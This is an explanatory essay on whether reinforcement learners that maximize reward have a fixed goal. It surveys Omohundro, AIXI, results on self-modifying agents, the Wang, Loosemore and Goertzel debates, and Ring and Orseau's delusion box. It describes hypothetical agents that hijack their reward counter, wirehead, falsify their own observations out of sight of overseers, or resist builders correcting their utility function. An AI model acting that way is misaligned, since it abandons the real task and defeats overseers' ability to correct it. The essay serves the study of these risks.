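# Whether Maximizing a Reward Signal Counts as Having a Fixed Goal

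## Reward, utility and the dispute over machine goals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Since about 2011, researchers who worry about the long-run behavior of advanced AI and researchers who are trying to build it have disagreed over whether such a program has the kind of goal that matters for safety, which is one that stays the same however much the program learns and that the program would defend against change. The disagreement began over idealized mathematical agents and now also covers language models and other systems that companies train partly by reward.

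Suppose engineers build a robot to make diamonds and train it by giving it a point for each one. A counter beside the output tray, within reach of the robot's arm, detects the diamonds and sends the points to the robot's learning program. After some months, the robot makes diamonds quickly and well. It might want diamonds, it might want points, or it might want nothing in particular and merely have habits that the points left behind. Its ordinary work can't show which, because it would make the same diamonds in all three cases. Its behavior would depend on which was true once it found that it could trip the counter by hand. A robot that wanted diamonds would have no use for the trick, while one that wanted points would use it at once. It is hard to say what a robot with only habits would do, since nothing in its training resembled the situation.

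### Reward, utility and two kinds of goal

At each step, a reinforcement learner receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. When an action brings more reward than usual, the learning procedure makes that action more likely in similar circumstances. Later rewards matter as well as immediate ones, though designers often discount them. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward now.

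People in the field commonly assume the reward hypothesis, which is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of some such number. If that is right, the robot's goal is points by definition, whatever its builders intended. But textbooks also place the computation of reward outside the agent, as something it cannot change at will, because the reward defines the task. The diamond robot breaks that convention because its counter, though outside its program, is within reach of its arm.

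A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome, or every possible history of actions and observations, and an agent uses these scores to rank its options. Reward arrives from a device one number at a time, after the event, whereas a utility function also covers outcomes that the agent only imagines, so the agent can plan with it. The robot could have a utility function that scores diamonds, or one that scores points, and its builders may well have written neither.

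*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines final goals as the ends an agent values for their own sakes; it pursues instrumental goals because they help with something else. If diamonds are the robot's final goal, points can matter to it only instrumentally, say because the builders scrap robots with low scores. If points are its final goal, diamonds are only a means of earning them, and the robot will drop diamonds once it finds an easier way to earn points. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns but has reason to keep its final goals unchanged. Even a drastic change in behavior therefore doesn't prove that the final goal has changed.

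### The Friendly AI thesis, and why a machine might guard its goals

The warnings came mostly from the Singularity Institute, a small Californian organization that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated safety as a design problem. He argued that an AI's psychology need not resemble a person's, and that its makers' decisions would determine many of the differences, including its goals. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that a machine that improves itself could become too powerful for anyone to stop. Its makers would therefore have to get its goals right beforehand, but nobody knows how to write down what people want. They imagined a "Golem Genie" that has vast power and follows instructions literally. Told to maximize pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies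 of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each replaying a single moment of bliss.

All this matters much more if a machine keeps the goal it starts with. If goals drifted as machines learned, a mistake at the start would be less serious, but careful design would also help less. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) offered a reason to think that machines would keep their goals.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk, starts with any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural networks or theorem provers. Such a system could rewrite its own software. A faster algorithm would benefit it for the rest of its existence, but a small error in its goals would harm it for just as long, so it has reason to examine any rewrite very carefully. It would judge the rewrite by its current goals. For example, a robot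 whose goal is to have diamonds would refuse to become one whose goal is to have sapphires, because it would predict a future with few diamonds.

Omohundro granted that builders might at first leave a system's goals "buried" in an algorithm. He argued that the system would make them explicit itself, because it would expect its later versions to keep rewriting themselves and would need to specify what those rewrites should serve. He also relied on the expected utility theorem from economics. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and gaining nothing by its own standards. A system without such faults behaves *as if* it maximized some utility function, but it need not contain one as a working part. The step from "as if" to a written function rests on his argument about planning for future rewrites, not on the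 theorem. His case does not need an explicit goal function at the outset, but it does need a system that has a goal and plans ahead for it, which a robot that acts only from habit may not be.

Omohundro admitted exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing a different one. A function might take so many resources to store that the agent deletes the parts it expects never to use. An agent might also come to value revenge, and let its rivals see this in order to deter them. Bostrom adds similar social cases, such as an agent that makes keeping promises a final goal so that others will make agreements with it.

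The talk also describes a case similar to the diamond robot, in which a chess-playing robot keeps an internal register of the games it has won. If its utility function is "make this register as big as possible", it can raise the number without playing chess. This is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centers pressed a button and ignored food. Omohundro's remedy was to define the utility function in terms of what one wants to happen in the world. In the abstract of *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) goes further and predicts that almost all systems will protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption". This is plausible for a robot that wants diamonds and uses the counter as a guide, but a robot that wants a high reading on the counter has a strong reason to corrupt it.

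### Agents that nobody can build

Because arguments about machines that do not exist are hard to check, some theorists turned to universal agents. These are imaginary agents with unlimited computing power that can learn any environment a computer program could generate. The best known is AIXI, which Hutter describes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). AIXI starts with essentially no knowledge of its world. It considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life. It discards any program that a new observation contradicts.

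Nobody can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that a computer could not reach AIXI's choices even by repeatedly revising a guess until it settled, although it could do so for a version that falls slightly short of the best. Hutter argues that AIXI is still worth studying because it gives practical programs a gold standard to aim at, and because a complete definition turns loose questions about very intelligent machines into mathematical ones. He imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward depends partly on its battery and the condition of its body and partly on a teacher. Hutter guessed that the robot would probably not hack its own reward system, since an early death would reduce its total reward, but he referred readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau for a formal treatment.

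*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines Omohundro's argument using idealized agents that can replace their own utility function at any step. Whether they will replace it depends on how they value the future.

Suppose the robot's utility function scores each step from 0 to 1 based on the diamonds it makes, the robot scores 0.5 at every step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Continuing to make diamonds is then worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + ... = 5. Now the robot discovers a command that would replace its utility function with one that scores every situation 1. With that function, it would have no reason to make more diamonds, so assume it would stop.

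| How the agent values the future | Keep the function | Swap it |
|---|---|---|
| "Hedonistic": scores each later step by the function it will have by then | 5 | 10 |
| "Ignorant": scores by its present function and assumes it will go on acting as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| "Realistic": scores by its present function and foresees how its changed self will act | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic robot makes the swap. The ignorant one is indifferent and may wreck itself by accident. The realistic one refuses because it expects only the half point from the step already under way if it swaps.

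The general proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal under its original utility function. A successor that would do worse in even one circumstance the agent considers possible has a lower expected score than staying the same, so the agent never chooses it. Any successor it does choose must therefore also act optimally, and the same argument applies to that successor. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved the result without that condition.

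Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds only if the agent foresees what a rewrite would do and judges the result by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent built to optimize the utility of each moment as it comes, which is how they characterize reinforcement learning, has an incentive to change its utility function. So maximizing something is not enough to make an agent protect its goal. The realistic agent, which meets both conditions, is also a hazard because it will resist its builders when they find a mistake in its utility function and try to correct it.

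The theorem also does not rule out tampering with the counter. A realistic robot whose utility function is "points received" will keep that function intact but may still trip the counter by hand, since that changes only the function's input. One machine can therefore have both a perfectly fixed goal and a hijacked reward signal. Learning does not count as self-modification in this framework. Standard learning algorithms change what an agent does in a given situation as it gains experience, but everything they do can be described by a single unchanging rule that maps the whole history to the next action.

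Philosophers still contest the informal argument. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler object that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned goal. This seems to weaken the claim that rationality *requires* an agent to keep its goals. It does less to weaken a prediction about the realistic agent, which is defined as comparing its options while it still has the old goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) addresses the related claim that machines will resist being switched off. It points out that even a pure goal maximizer may have a broad set of final goals, so one has to show that survival serves the whole set.

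### The two halves of the question

The people who issued the warnings published alongside the people who hoped to build general AI. The fourth conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Mountain View in August 2011, included Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) and Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011), which proposed agents that learn their utility function from experience. Some of the builders rejected the premise of the warnings. They argued that a machine that really learned would contain no explicit goal function for anyone to get wrong. One possible reply, based on the idealized agents, is that an agent that maximizes reward has one aim by definition, no matter how much it learns.

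The reply applies only partly to the warnings. Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind a future design with a utility function over states of the world, such as a robot whose utility depends on diamonds rather than points. They explain in a footnote that by an advanced AI's goal system they do not mean that of "today's reinforcement learning agents". Such an agent might hijack its own reward, they write, and might never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

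Part of the dispute is therefore about what the mathematical results on idealized agents establish, and whether the unchanging goal they describe is the kind the warnings were about. The other part concerns machines that people actually train. Training used points to adjust the workshop robot's settings over many months, but that does not mean the robot now works out which action will bring the most points and takes it. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a trained system without becoming the system's goal. If he is right, the robot might not be a reward maximizer, even if every theorem about reward maximizers is true.

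## The claim that a learning machine would have no explicit goal function

Pei Wang, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel were trying to build general AI, and all three thought the people issuing the warnings had the wrong idea of what would drive such a machine. None of them said that a learning machine has no goals. Wang's machine has many goals, each a sentence in a formal language. Loosemore expected motives to be spread across many parts of the machine and to be very stable. Goertzel defined intelligence by the achievement of goals, but doubted that a real mind would run on explicit goals alone.

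### Wang's machine with many goals

Wang made his case in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, a paper in the proceedings of the fifth conference on artificial general intelligence (Bach, Goertzel and Iklé 2012). He uses "goal" broadly, to mean whatever a process in the machine is moving toward, whether or not the machine represents it explicitly.

Wang starts with an ordinary computer program. Its programmer chooses a final state, the program reaches it and stops, and the goal is gone. Several programs can run side by side because one usually doesn't prevent another from finishing. Wang thinks a general system would be different. Some of its goals, such as protecting itself, would never be finished. Its goals would also conflict with each other and change with experience, and after a while it would have some that nobody gave it.

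The argument depends on Wang's view that intelligence is adapting to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. A machine has to use its beliefs to find means to its ends. If the diamond robot believes that a clean press makes better diamonds, it adopts a clean press as a derived goal. But the belief is only a summary of experience, and it may be wrong. The cleaning fluid might slowly ruin the seals, for example. The derived goal would then work against the goal it came from, and the robot could not have ruled this out beforehand without knowledge it lacks.

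The machine's memory is also limited, and remembering why it adopted each goal and checking those reasons before every action would take more resources than it has. Wang's design therefore lets a derived goal operate independently of its parent goal, so the robot may keep cleaning the press long after it has given up on diamonds. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described how people come to do for its own sake what they first did as a means, and called this the functional autonomy of motives. Wang calls the general phenomenon "goal alienation" in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, whose section on goals he was citing by April 2012. He credits it with much that people admire in themselves, including art, music and games.

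Wang built these ideas into a reasoning system called NARS. A goal in NARS is a statement that the system tries to make true. Each goal has a "desire-value", which measures the evidence that the statement is desirable and has the same form as the truth-value of a belief. Both values have two parts. Frequency is the share of the evidence that is favorable, and confidence is the ratio of the evidence so far to the total the system will have at some point in the near future. For example, if a clean press came before good diamonds in 8 of 10 runs, the belief that one leads to the other has a frequency of 0.8. If "the near future" means one more run, its confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91. Confidence never reaches 1, because more evidence can always come in.

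Before NARS can act on a derived goal, the goal adjusts the desire-value of its statement, which also reflects the system's other goals. A goal of saving cleaning fluid, for example, would lower the desire-value of a clean press. NARS pursues the clean press only if the resulting desire-value is high enough and its beliefs include a way to achieve it. Each task also has a separate priority, which determines how often the system works on it. Priorities decay, and NARS deletes the lowest-priority tasks when storage runs short.

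So this machine has many explicit goals, but none that governs the rest. Wang grants that a mathematician could treat the whole collection as a single goal, much as a physicist replaces several forces with their resultant. But that goal would change from moment to moment, and he thinks it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to design a machine that way. He therefore advises against building general AI in any framework that assumes a single goal, and he names reinforcement learning as one of them. A proof that reward maximizers have one unchanging goal would therefore not have contradicted him.

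In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (April 2012), Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute told Wang that his notion of general AI was broader than Wang's. Wang answered that a notion broad enough to cover both NARS and the universal agent AIXI might support no interesting conclusions. By Wang's definition, AIXI is not intelligent because it does not have to cope with limited knowledge and resources, and he thought almost nothing Muehlhauser had said about it was relevant to NARS or to most existing projects. Muehlhauser replied that his notion covered both kinds of system because either kind, if someone built it successfully, could use resources efficiently to achieve goals.

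### Does limited knowledge make drift unavoidable?

Yudkowsky hoped for an AI whose goals would stay knowably stable through many rounds of self-modification, but Wang thought this possible only for an axiomatic system with unlimited resources. Wang agreed with Omohundro that a general system would probably come to seek resources and its own survival. But he thought a system with many goals need not pursue any of them regardless of the consequences, and he proposed keeping dangerous goals from becoming dominant, as people mostly do with their own. He expected safety to come mainly from education, meaning control over the machine's experience, especially early on.

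Muehlhauser replied with Bostrom's point that a machine's instrumental goals will adapt while its final goals stay the same. If its only final goal is to finish *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes, nobody can predict each move, but one can be fairly confident that the moves will serve that goal. Wang ended the exchange by writing that they had made their different beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would not be an efficient use of their time.

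Wang sorts goals by whether people gave them to the machine or the machine derived them, while Muehlhauser sorts them by whether the machine values them for their own sakes. A goal that began as a means can become something the machine pursues for itself, which is what functional autonomy describes. In NARS this can happen without anything having decided that it should, so it isn't enough to answer Wang by saying that only the instrumental goals change. The theorem on realistic agents doesn't help Muehlhauser much either, since it concerns agents that foresee the effects of a deliberate rewrite, and the goals in Wang's system change through ordinary learning and forgetting.

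Still, Wang calls all this "inevitable", which seems too strong. He shows that goals will drift in a machine that forgets why it adopted them, but not that every machine with limited memory must forget. A goal stated in one sentence takes up almost no memory, so a designer could exempt the original goal from decay and have the machine periodically recheck its most important derived goals against it. The checks would be fallible, but they would slow the drift. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang considers only the extreme alternative, a machine that derives nothing it cannot prove consistent with its original goals. He argues plausibly that such a machine would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer, but many designs are possible between that extreme and NARS.

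Goal drift isn't reassuring in any case. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that people are bad at raising children, who often grow up to be awful, and that a machine would lack the drives and physical limits that make most humans predictable. If Wang is right, carefully designing a machine's initial goals won't ensure that it behaves well, but it won't necessarily behave well without that design either. Wang told Muehlhauser that even a machine with perfectly agreeable goals could do damage out of ignorance.

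Another complaint concerned his claim that some goals would be vague. A reader commenting on *Pei Wang*, an October 2012 post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong, argued that if a machine's goals are formally defined, they are precise, and only people's descriptions of them are vague. That is true of the sentence that NARS stores, but less clearly true of what would count as achieving it when the sentence is something like "survive" and the system has to work out what that requires as it goes along.

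### Loosemore's motives without a goal stack

Loosemore made his bluntest remarks after 2012. He was criticizing the goal stack, a design in which the machine stores a top-level goal as an explicit statement, breaks it into subgoals and works through them.

In a mailing-list message of August 2005, *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore described an AI capable of improving itself as having two parts: an intelligence, and beneath it a motivational system that determines what the intelligence feels compelled to do. The default motive was curiosity, without which the machine would lie idle. That October he proposed a "motivational/emotional system" distinct from the immediate goal stack, in a passage that Michael Wilson (2005) quotes and criticizes in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*. At this stage, his design still had a goal stack, with the motivational system beneath it. Loosemore wanted to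 put small systems of this kind into simple virtual worlds, threaten them, and look for signs of breakdown. Wilson thought the experiments were reasonable in outline but extremely unsafe in practice, because he considered it too dangerous to search for a stable, friendly motivational system by trial and error.

When Omohundro published his list of basic drives in 2008, Loosemore objected that it tacitly assumed a goal-stack machine. Such a machine, he argued, can handle "put the red pyramid on top of the green block", but it has to interpret "improve thyself" first, and nothing in the stack determines which of countless interpretations it will choose. His correspondent replied that the goal was indeterminate only because Loosemore had left out any standard for judging success, and that the weighted sum of all the urges and constraints in Loosemore's own design would amount to a utility function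 anyway.

The clearest account from before 2012 is Loosemore's *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (2011), a message of 2 February. He describes thinking as a process in which many simple agents adjust to their neighbors until they settle into a stable pattern. Signals from the eye hold some agents in place, and the pattern forms around them. Motivation works similarly, through a diffuse collection of agents that push the process in certain directions, and no single component contains the goal. Because a very large number of constraints reinforce one another, a bizarre new motive would have to break many of them at once, and the system would settle back instead. Loosemore would leave out the selfish and aggressive parts of human motivation. He predicts that a machine that began with empathy for people would keep it and, if it could redesign itself, would do so in a way that preserved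 it.

Loosemore's prediction that the machine's motives would remain stable is very close to Omohundro's conclusion, but he reaches it without a utility function. He disagrees with Wang, who expected a machine's many goals to drift as they became detached from the goals they came from. Loosemore thought motives would remain stable because many constraints would hold one another in place. We therefore can't infer much about whether a machine's aims will change from whether it has a single explicit goal function. Loosemore supported his prediction with an analogy rather than a model or a measurement, saying that a stray cosmic ray is as unlikely to make the machine violent as to give a person a working third arm. If the builders got the first version wrong, the same constraints would presumably protect a bad set of motives too.

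In 2014 he presented *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, which argues that stories about an AI turning on people despite having been programmed to be friendly are incoherent. Defending the paper about a year later, he said that a large community of real AI builders considered a goal stack based on a utility function so unworkable that nobody would ever use it in a real AI. He said he had rejected the approach in the mid-1980s. His evidence was conversations with colleagues, and he admitted that most of the people he knew had not yet reached the stage where they needed to think about motivation. Those conversations are evidence of what the builders disliked, but only very weak evidence of what works.

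*A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (Hawes, 2011) starts from a futuristic household robot and divides the design problem into three: how to encode the robot's needs, how to generate particular goals from them, and how to choose which goals to act on. This supports the view that designers expected robots to have several goals, but not that those goals would be implicit, since the first step is to encode the needs they come from.

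### Goertzel up to 2012

Goertzel, who founded the conference series on artificial general intelligence and chaired a company called Novamente, is the hardest of the three to place. In March 2002, in *Novamente goal system*, he circulated a draft describing a part of his planned AI called the "MaximizeFriendliness GoalNode", which he said was very close to Yudkowsky's idea of Friendliness. The GoalNode is a clear example of an explicit goal built into a machine as a component.

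In *Goals and Meta-Goals* (2010), he distinguishes a system's implicit goals from its explicit ones. Implicit goals are the functions that an outside observer would say the system was trying to maximize, and explicit goals are those it models itself as pursuing. He illustrates how the two can differ with his own conduct at a startup, Webmind. He believed he was giving equal weight to making money and to building advanced AI. Looking back, he put the weights at perhaps 30% for money and 70% for AI.

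In the same essay, Goertzel argued that a mind can never change its top-level goal by pursuing a goal. If it revises goal G1 in order to serve goal G, then G was the top-level goal, not G1. A top-level goal can change only through spontaneous activity that serves no goal, and Goertzel thought growing minds would have plenty of that. Omohundro could accept that a machine that only pursued its goals would have no occasion to revise the top one, so the disagreement is over whether real machines would be like that. Goertzel expected some future minds to be far more goal-driven than people are, and thought others might be far less so.

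In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, an exchange that began on 13 January 2012, Goertzel says he has always advocated a view of intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". On this view the goal could be anything, even reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He says that keeping the goal strictly separate from the methods for achieving it is very useful and guides his practical work. Anyone who quotes him as denying that intelligent machines have goals has to explain this passage. In the same message, though, he calls the Mickey Mouse goal stupid and wishes for an account of intelligence that would show why. A week later he describes the goal-based definition as provisional. He also mentions GOLEM, his own design for a self-modifying AI that might keep its initial goals, though he doesn't know whether anyone could build it.

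His doubts had grown by 10 March. He wrote that it may be impossible to create a highly intelligent real-world system driven strictly by explicit goals, because pursuing such goals takes much more computation than other kinds of thinking. Part of the system's behavior would then come from implicit processes interacting with its surroundings, and it might naturally drift from some goals toward others. He added that he had no rigorous argument for this, and that Muehlhauser had none for the opposite.

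In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (April 2012), Goertzel responded to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. Goertzel thought this might be true but didn't care, because the practical question is which combinations are likely. He proposed an "interdependency thesis" instead, which holds that in the actual world, levels of intelligence will be highly correlated with particular ranges of goals. The two theses are compatible, because a combination can be possible but unlikely. He also doubted that anyone could usefully describe a superhuman mind as optimizing anything.

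Goertzel's argument about how much computing is required is the most concrete one here, but it proves less than he wanted. It gives a good reason to think that a machine won't consult its goal before every step. A strong chess player doesn't either. Many of the player's moves come from habits trained for winning, and the player can return to that aim when a position is strange. A machine's habits might drift from its goal if nothing checked them, but the argument doesn't show that they would go unchecked.

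### Five meanings of "fixed goal"

People in these exchanges mix up at least five claims. When they say that an agent has a fixed goal, they may mean that it contains the goal as a distinct part that it uses to make decisions, that the goal never changes, that the agent has only one goal, that the goal concerns the world and not just the agent's own inputs, or merely that the agent behaves as if it had a goal. The table applies each claim to a thermostat, a person whose aims change with age, and the diamond robot.

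| Meaning | Thermostat set to 20°C | Person | Diamond robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distinct part contains the goal | Yes, the dial | None that anyone has found | Unclear: the counter is a distinct part, but the trained robot may never consult it |
| The goal never changes | Only while nobody turns the dial | No | The rule for awarding points stays the same; what the robot pursues may not |
| There is only one goal | Yes | No | There is one score, but perhaps many habits |
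| The goal concerns the world | No, only the sensor reading | Often | Yes if it wants diamonds, no if it wants points |
| It behaves as if it had a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat has a single explicit goal, the temperature set on its dial, and nobody is afraid of it. It doesn't resist when someone turns the dial, because it has no model of a future in which the new setting would matter. It also responds only to the temperature at its sensor, so a candle burning next to the sensor can keep the heating off while the rest of the room is cold.

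A person is nearly the reverse. Take a woman who wanted at twenty to win piano competitions and at sixty wants to see her grandchildren settled. She has always had several aims, they have changed over time, and no surgeon could find a separate part of her that stores them. Yet her aims concern the world. She wants her grandchildren to be safe, and would refuse a drug that only convinced her they were. Someone could apply Muehlhauser's argument against Wang to her as well, and insist that her one constant goal was her own satisfaction, with pianos and grandchildren only means to it. In her case, the drug offers a test. If she refuses it, her satisfaction was not the only thing she valued for its own sake.

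Whether the robot has a fixed goal depends largely on which part of the system we mean. The builders set the rule for awarding points on the first day and never changed it. But that rule describes how the counter works, and what months of training produced in the robot is a separate question.

Wang accepts that the machine contains explicit goals, but denies that a general system's goal is single or unchanging. Loosemore denies that any one part contains the goal, and thinks the motives can be made to last. By March 2012, Goertzel doubted that explicit goals could be the only thing driving a very intelligent machine, and suspected they would drift. The critics' arguments depend very little on whether the goal concerns the world or the inputs, although that determines whether the robot trips its own counter.

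The warnings don't depend on all five either. Omohundro's argument requires the machine to keep its goal over time, but the goal need not be a separate component. Wang's and Goertzel's arguments about drift directly challenge that condition. Loosemore's position supports the condition, even though he is hostile to utility functions.

### A utility function for any behavior

A quick way to answer all three critics would be to say that their machines maximize some utility function whether the builders wrote one or not. This is true, but it is far too easy. Take any program P that chooses its next action from the history so far, and define a second agent in two lines:

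1. Score a history 1 if every action in it is the one P would have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise.
2. Always take the action with the highest expected score.

The second agent does exactly what P does. If it copies P at every step it is certain to score 1, and a single departure leaves it with 0 whatever happens afterwards. Nothing here depends on what P is like, so the construction works for every computable behavior. Dewey used one of this kind in an early version of *Learning what to value* to show that any agent can take the form of a utility maximizer. (His reply that a reward learner does have a final goal is a separate argument, about a much narrower class of agents.)

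This method gives a utility function to a thermostat, a stone and a pianist alike. The thermostat's function assigns 1 to histories in which the heating comes on below 20°C, and the stone's assigns 1 to histories in which it lies still. The pianist's assigns 1 to a life of competitions at twenty and grandchildren at sixty, so it has stayed the same since she was born, even though her interests change.

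Suppose the robot faces twenty yes-or-no choices. It can make them in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different ways, and for each way there is a utility function that ranks it first. Saying that the robot maximizes one of these functions therefore doesn't rule out any of the ways it could choose, and nobody can pick the right function without already knowing what the robot will do.

Critics of the construction pointed out that P makes the whole decision. The second agent runs P to find out which action P would take, gives that action the label 1, and then chooses the action with that label. The labeling and choosing add nothing. Defenders replied that those steps make the second agent a utility maximizer, and that the point was to show that no computable agent falls outside the framework. They are right that none does, and this refutes the claim that a utility function *cannot* describe a person or a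 learning machine.

But the conclusions people usually draw about utility maximizers don't carry over. Omohundro expects a maximizer to gather resources, but the stone's function gives it no reason to gather any. His argument that machines will protect their goals doesn't carry over either. Suppose P makes diamonds for ninety-nine days and then rewrites itself to make sapphires. The function built from P gives its top score to exactly that history, so the robot has maximized the same utility function throughout, even though it switched from diamonds to sapphires.

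The same looseness affects Omohundro's example of a traveler whose preferences among three cities lead to driving in circles. This behavior is a fault only if the preferences are about which city to be in. Someone who likes driving in circles has consistent preferences about routes and is getting what they want. The expected utility theorem constrains behavior only once someone has specified the outcomes, and it constrains almost nothing if every complete history counts as a separate outcome.

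Goertzel had made this point by 2010, writing that pretty much any series of actions can count as an attempt to maximize some quantity, and that one should ask whether this is a simple and natural way to model the behavior. For the diamond robot, that means choosing a short function in advance and testing whether it predicts a case that wasn't used to choose it. "It maximizes diamonds" and "it maximizes points" are both short enough, and each can be tested by seeing what the robot does when the counter is within reach of its arm. The theorists' idealized reward maximizer is an easier case because its definition fixes the function before it acts. That function scores each history by the reward it contains.

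## Reward written as a utility function, and the delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) defined a general utility maximizer, of which the reward maximizer is one case. They argued that a reward maximizer would falsify its own observations if it could, and that two other agents that receive no reward would do the same.

### Three lines that define an agent

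The definition starts from a history h, the list of everything the agent has done and observed so far. If the agent then takes action a, the history becomes ha, and if it then observes o, the history becomes hao. The agent chooses its next action like this:

1. Next action = the action a with the highest vₜ(ha)
2. vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) × vₜ(hao)
3. vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) × u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

The letter v stands for value, so in the first line the agent chooses the most valuable action. The agent can't be sure what it will observe afterwards, so the second line averages over every possible observation. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the agent's beliefs, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent gives to observing o after taking action a.

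The third line gives the value of a history once the observation has arrived. It adds the score for the present step to the value of the best action available next. The utility function u supplies the score, which lies between 0 and 1. |h| is the number of steps in the history, t is the step at which the agent decides, and the horizon function w sets how much a score at step |h| counts in that decision. Because the second and third lines refer to each other, the agent must look ahead through a branching tree of actions and observations, as far as w gives steps nonzero weight.

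Suppose the diamond robot chooses in this way and gives equal weight to its next three rewards. Each run of its press has a 0.4 chance of making a diamond, which earns a point. The robot can also spend a step cleaning the press, which earns nothing but, it believes, will raise the chance to 0.9. Running the press three times has an expected reward of 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2. Cleaning it first and then running it twice has an expected reward of 0 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the robot cleans. If it gave weight only to the next reward, it would run the dirty press, because 0.4 is more than 0.

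### Reward as the score

To get a reinforcement-learning agent, Ring and Orseau split each observation into a reward r, between 0 and 1, and everything else, such as a camera image. They set u(h) = r, where r is the latest reward in the history. The horizon function is 1 for the present step and the next m steps, and 0 after that. The robot above has m = 2. Nothing else in the three lines changes. Since the third line adds up the scores, the agent maximizes the total reward it expects within its horizon.

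AIXI is the same agent with particular beliefs. Its preference for shorter programs takes the form of an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)) for each program q, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and a 13-bit program with 1/8,192. Hutter writes the whole agent in one line, in which the brackets after each "max" or "Σ" name what it ranges over:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

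Here k is the present step and m is the last step of AIXI's lifetime. The final sum runs over every program that produces this sequence of observations and rewards given these actions. The alternating "max" and "Σ" write out the three lines above in full: choose the best action, average over what might follow, choose again, and so on to the end. The square brackets contain the total future reward. Hutter's original paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), calls this total "credit" and identifies it with the utility function.

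All of AIXI's learning happens in the final sum. Suppose a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program have both predicted everything so far. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI's predictions mostly follow it. If the next observation contradicts the shorter program, that program is removed from the sum and the predictions follow the longer one. AIXI may then behave completely differently, but the expression in square brackets does not change.

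After some weeks the robot learns that cleaning raises the chance of a diamond only to 0.5. Cleaning first is now worth 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, which is less than 1.2, so the robot stops cleaning. Its beliefs and behavior have changed, but it still scores a history by the latest reward. Because it recalculates the value of cleaning each time it decides, it can't keep cleaning out of habit after the reason is gone, as it could have in Wang's system.

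*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, runs simplified agents of this kind in a small grid where one square dispenses reward. In one version, the agent knows the layout but not which square has the dispenser, so it starts by treating every open square as a candidate. As it walks, it moves probability from the squares it has visited to those it hasn't. A single payout rules out every other square, and the agent has nothing left to search for. An observer would see it explore and then stop exploring, though it was pursuing reward throughout.

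Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent and AIXI both have a constant scoring rule, but the former's goal is slightly less fixed because its horizon moves. If each step is a day and m = 2, then on Monday the robot counts rewards from Monday through Wednesday, and on Wednesday it counts rewards from Wednesday through Friday. On Monday it might plan to run the press on Wednesday, because any reward for cleaning that day would arrive after Wednesday. On Wednesday it might clean instead, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Hutter's formula avoids this by fixing m as the end of the agent's life, so AIXI's horizon stays the same.

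### The delusion box

Theorists usually model the agent as separate from its environment. It sends out actions and receives observations, but it can't alter the channel that carries them. Ring and Orseau thought this unrealistic, because an agent in the real world will have a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including whatever feeds its sensors.

Ring and Orseau modeled that control with a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of the world (the "inner environment"). Observations from the inner environment pass through the box, which can change them before they reach the agent. The agent writes the box's program. Each of its actions has two parts, one that affects the inner environment and one that tells the box how to transform the next observation. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment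 can't read the program, so nobody in the workshop could catch the robot by inspecting the program.

The counter within reach of the diamond robot's arm is a crude delusion box. The robot gets points for diamonds if it leaves the counter alone, but if it holds the trigger down, it gets a point at every step whether or not there is a diamond in the tray.

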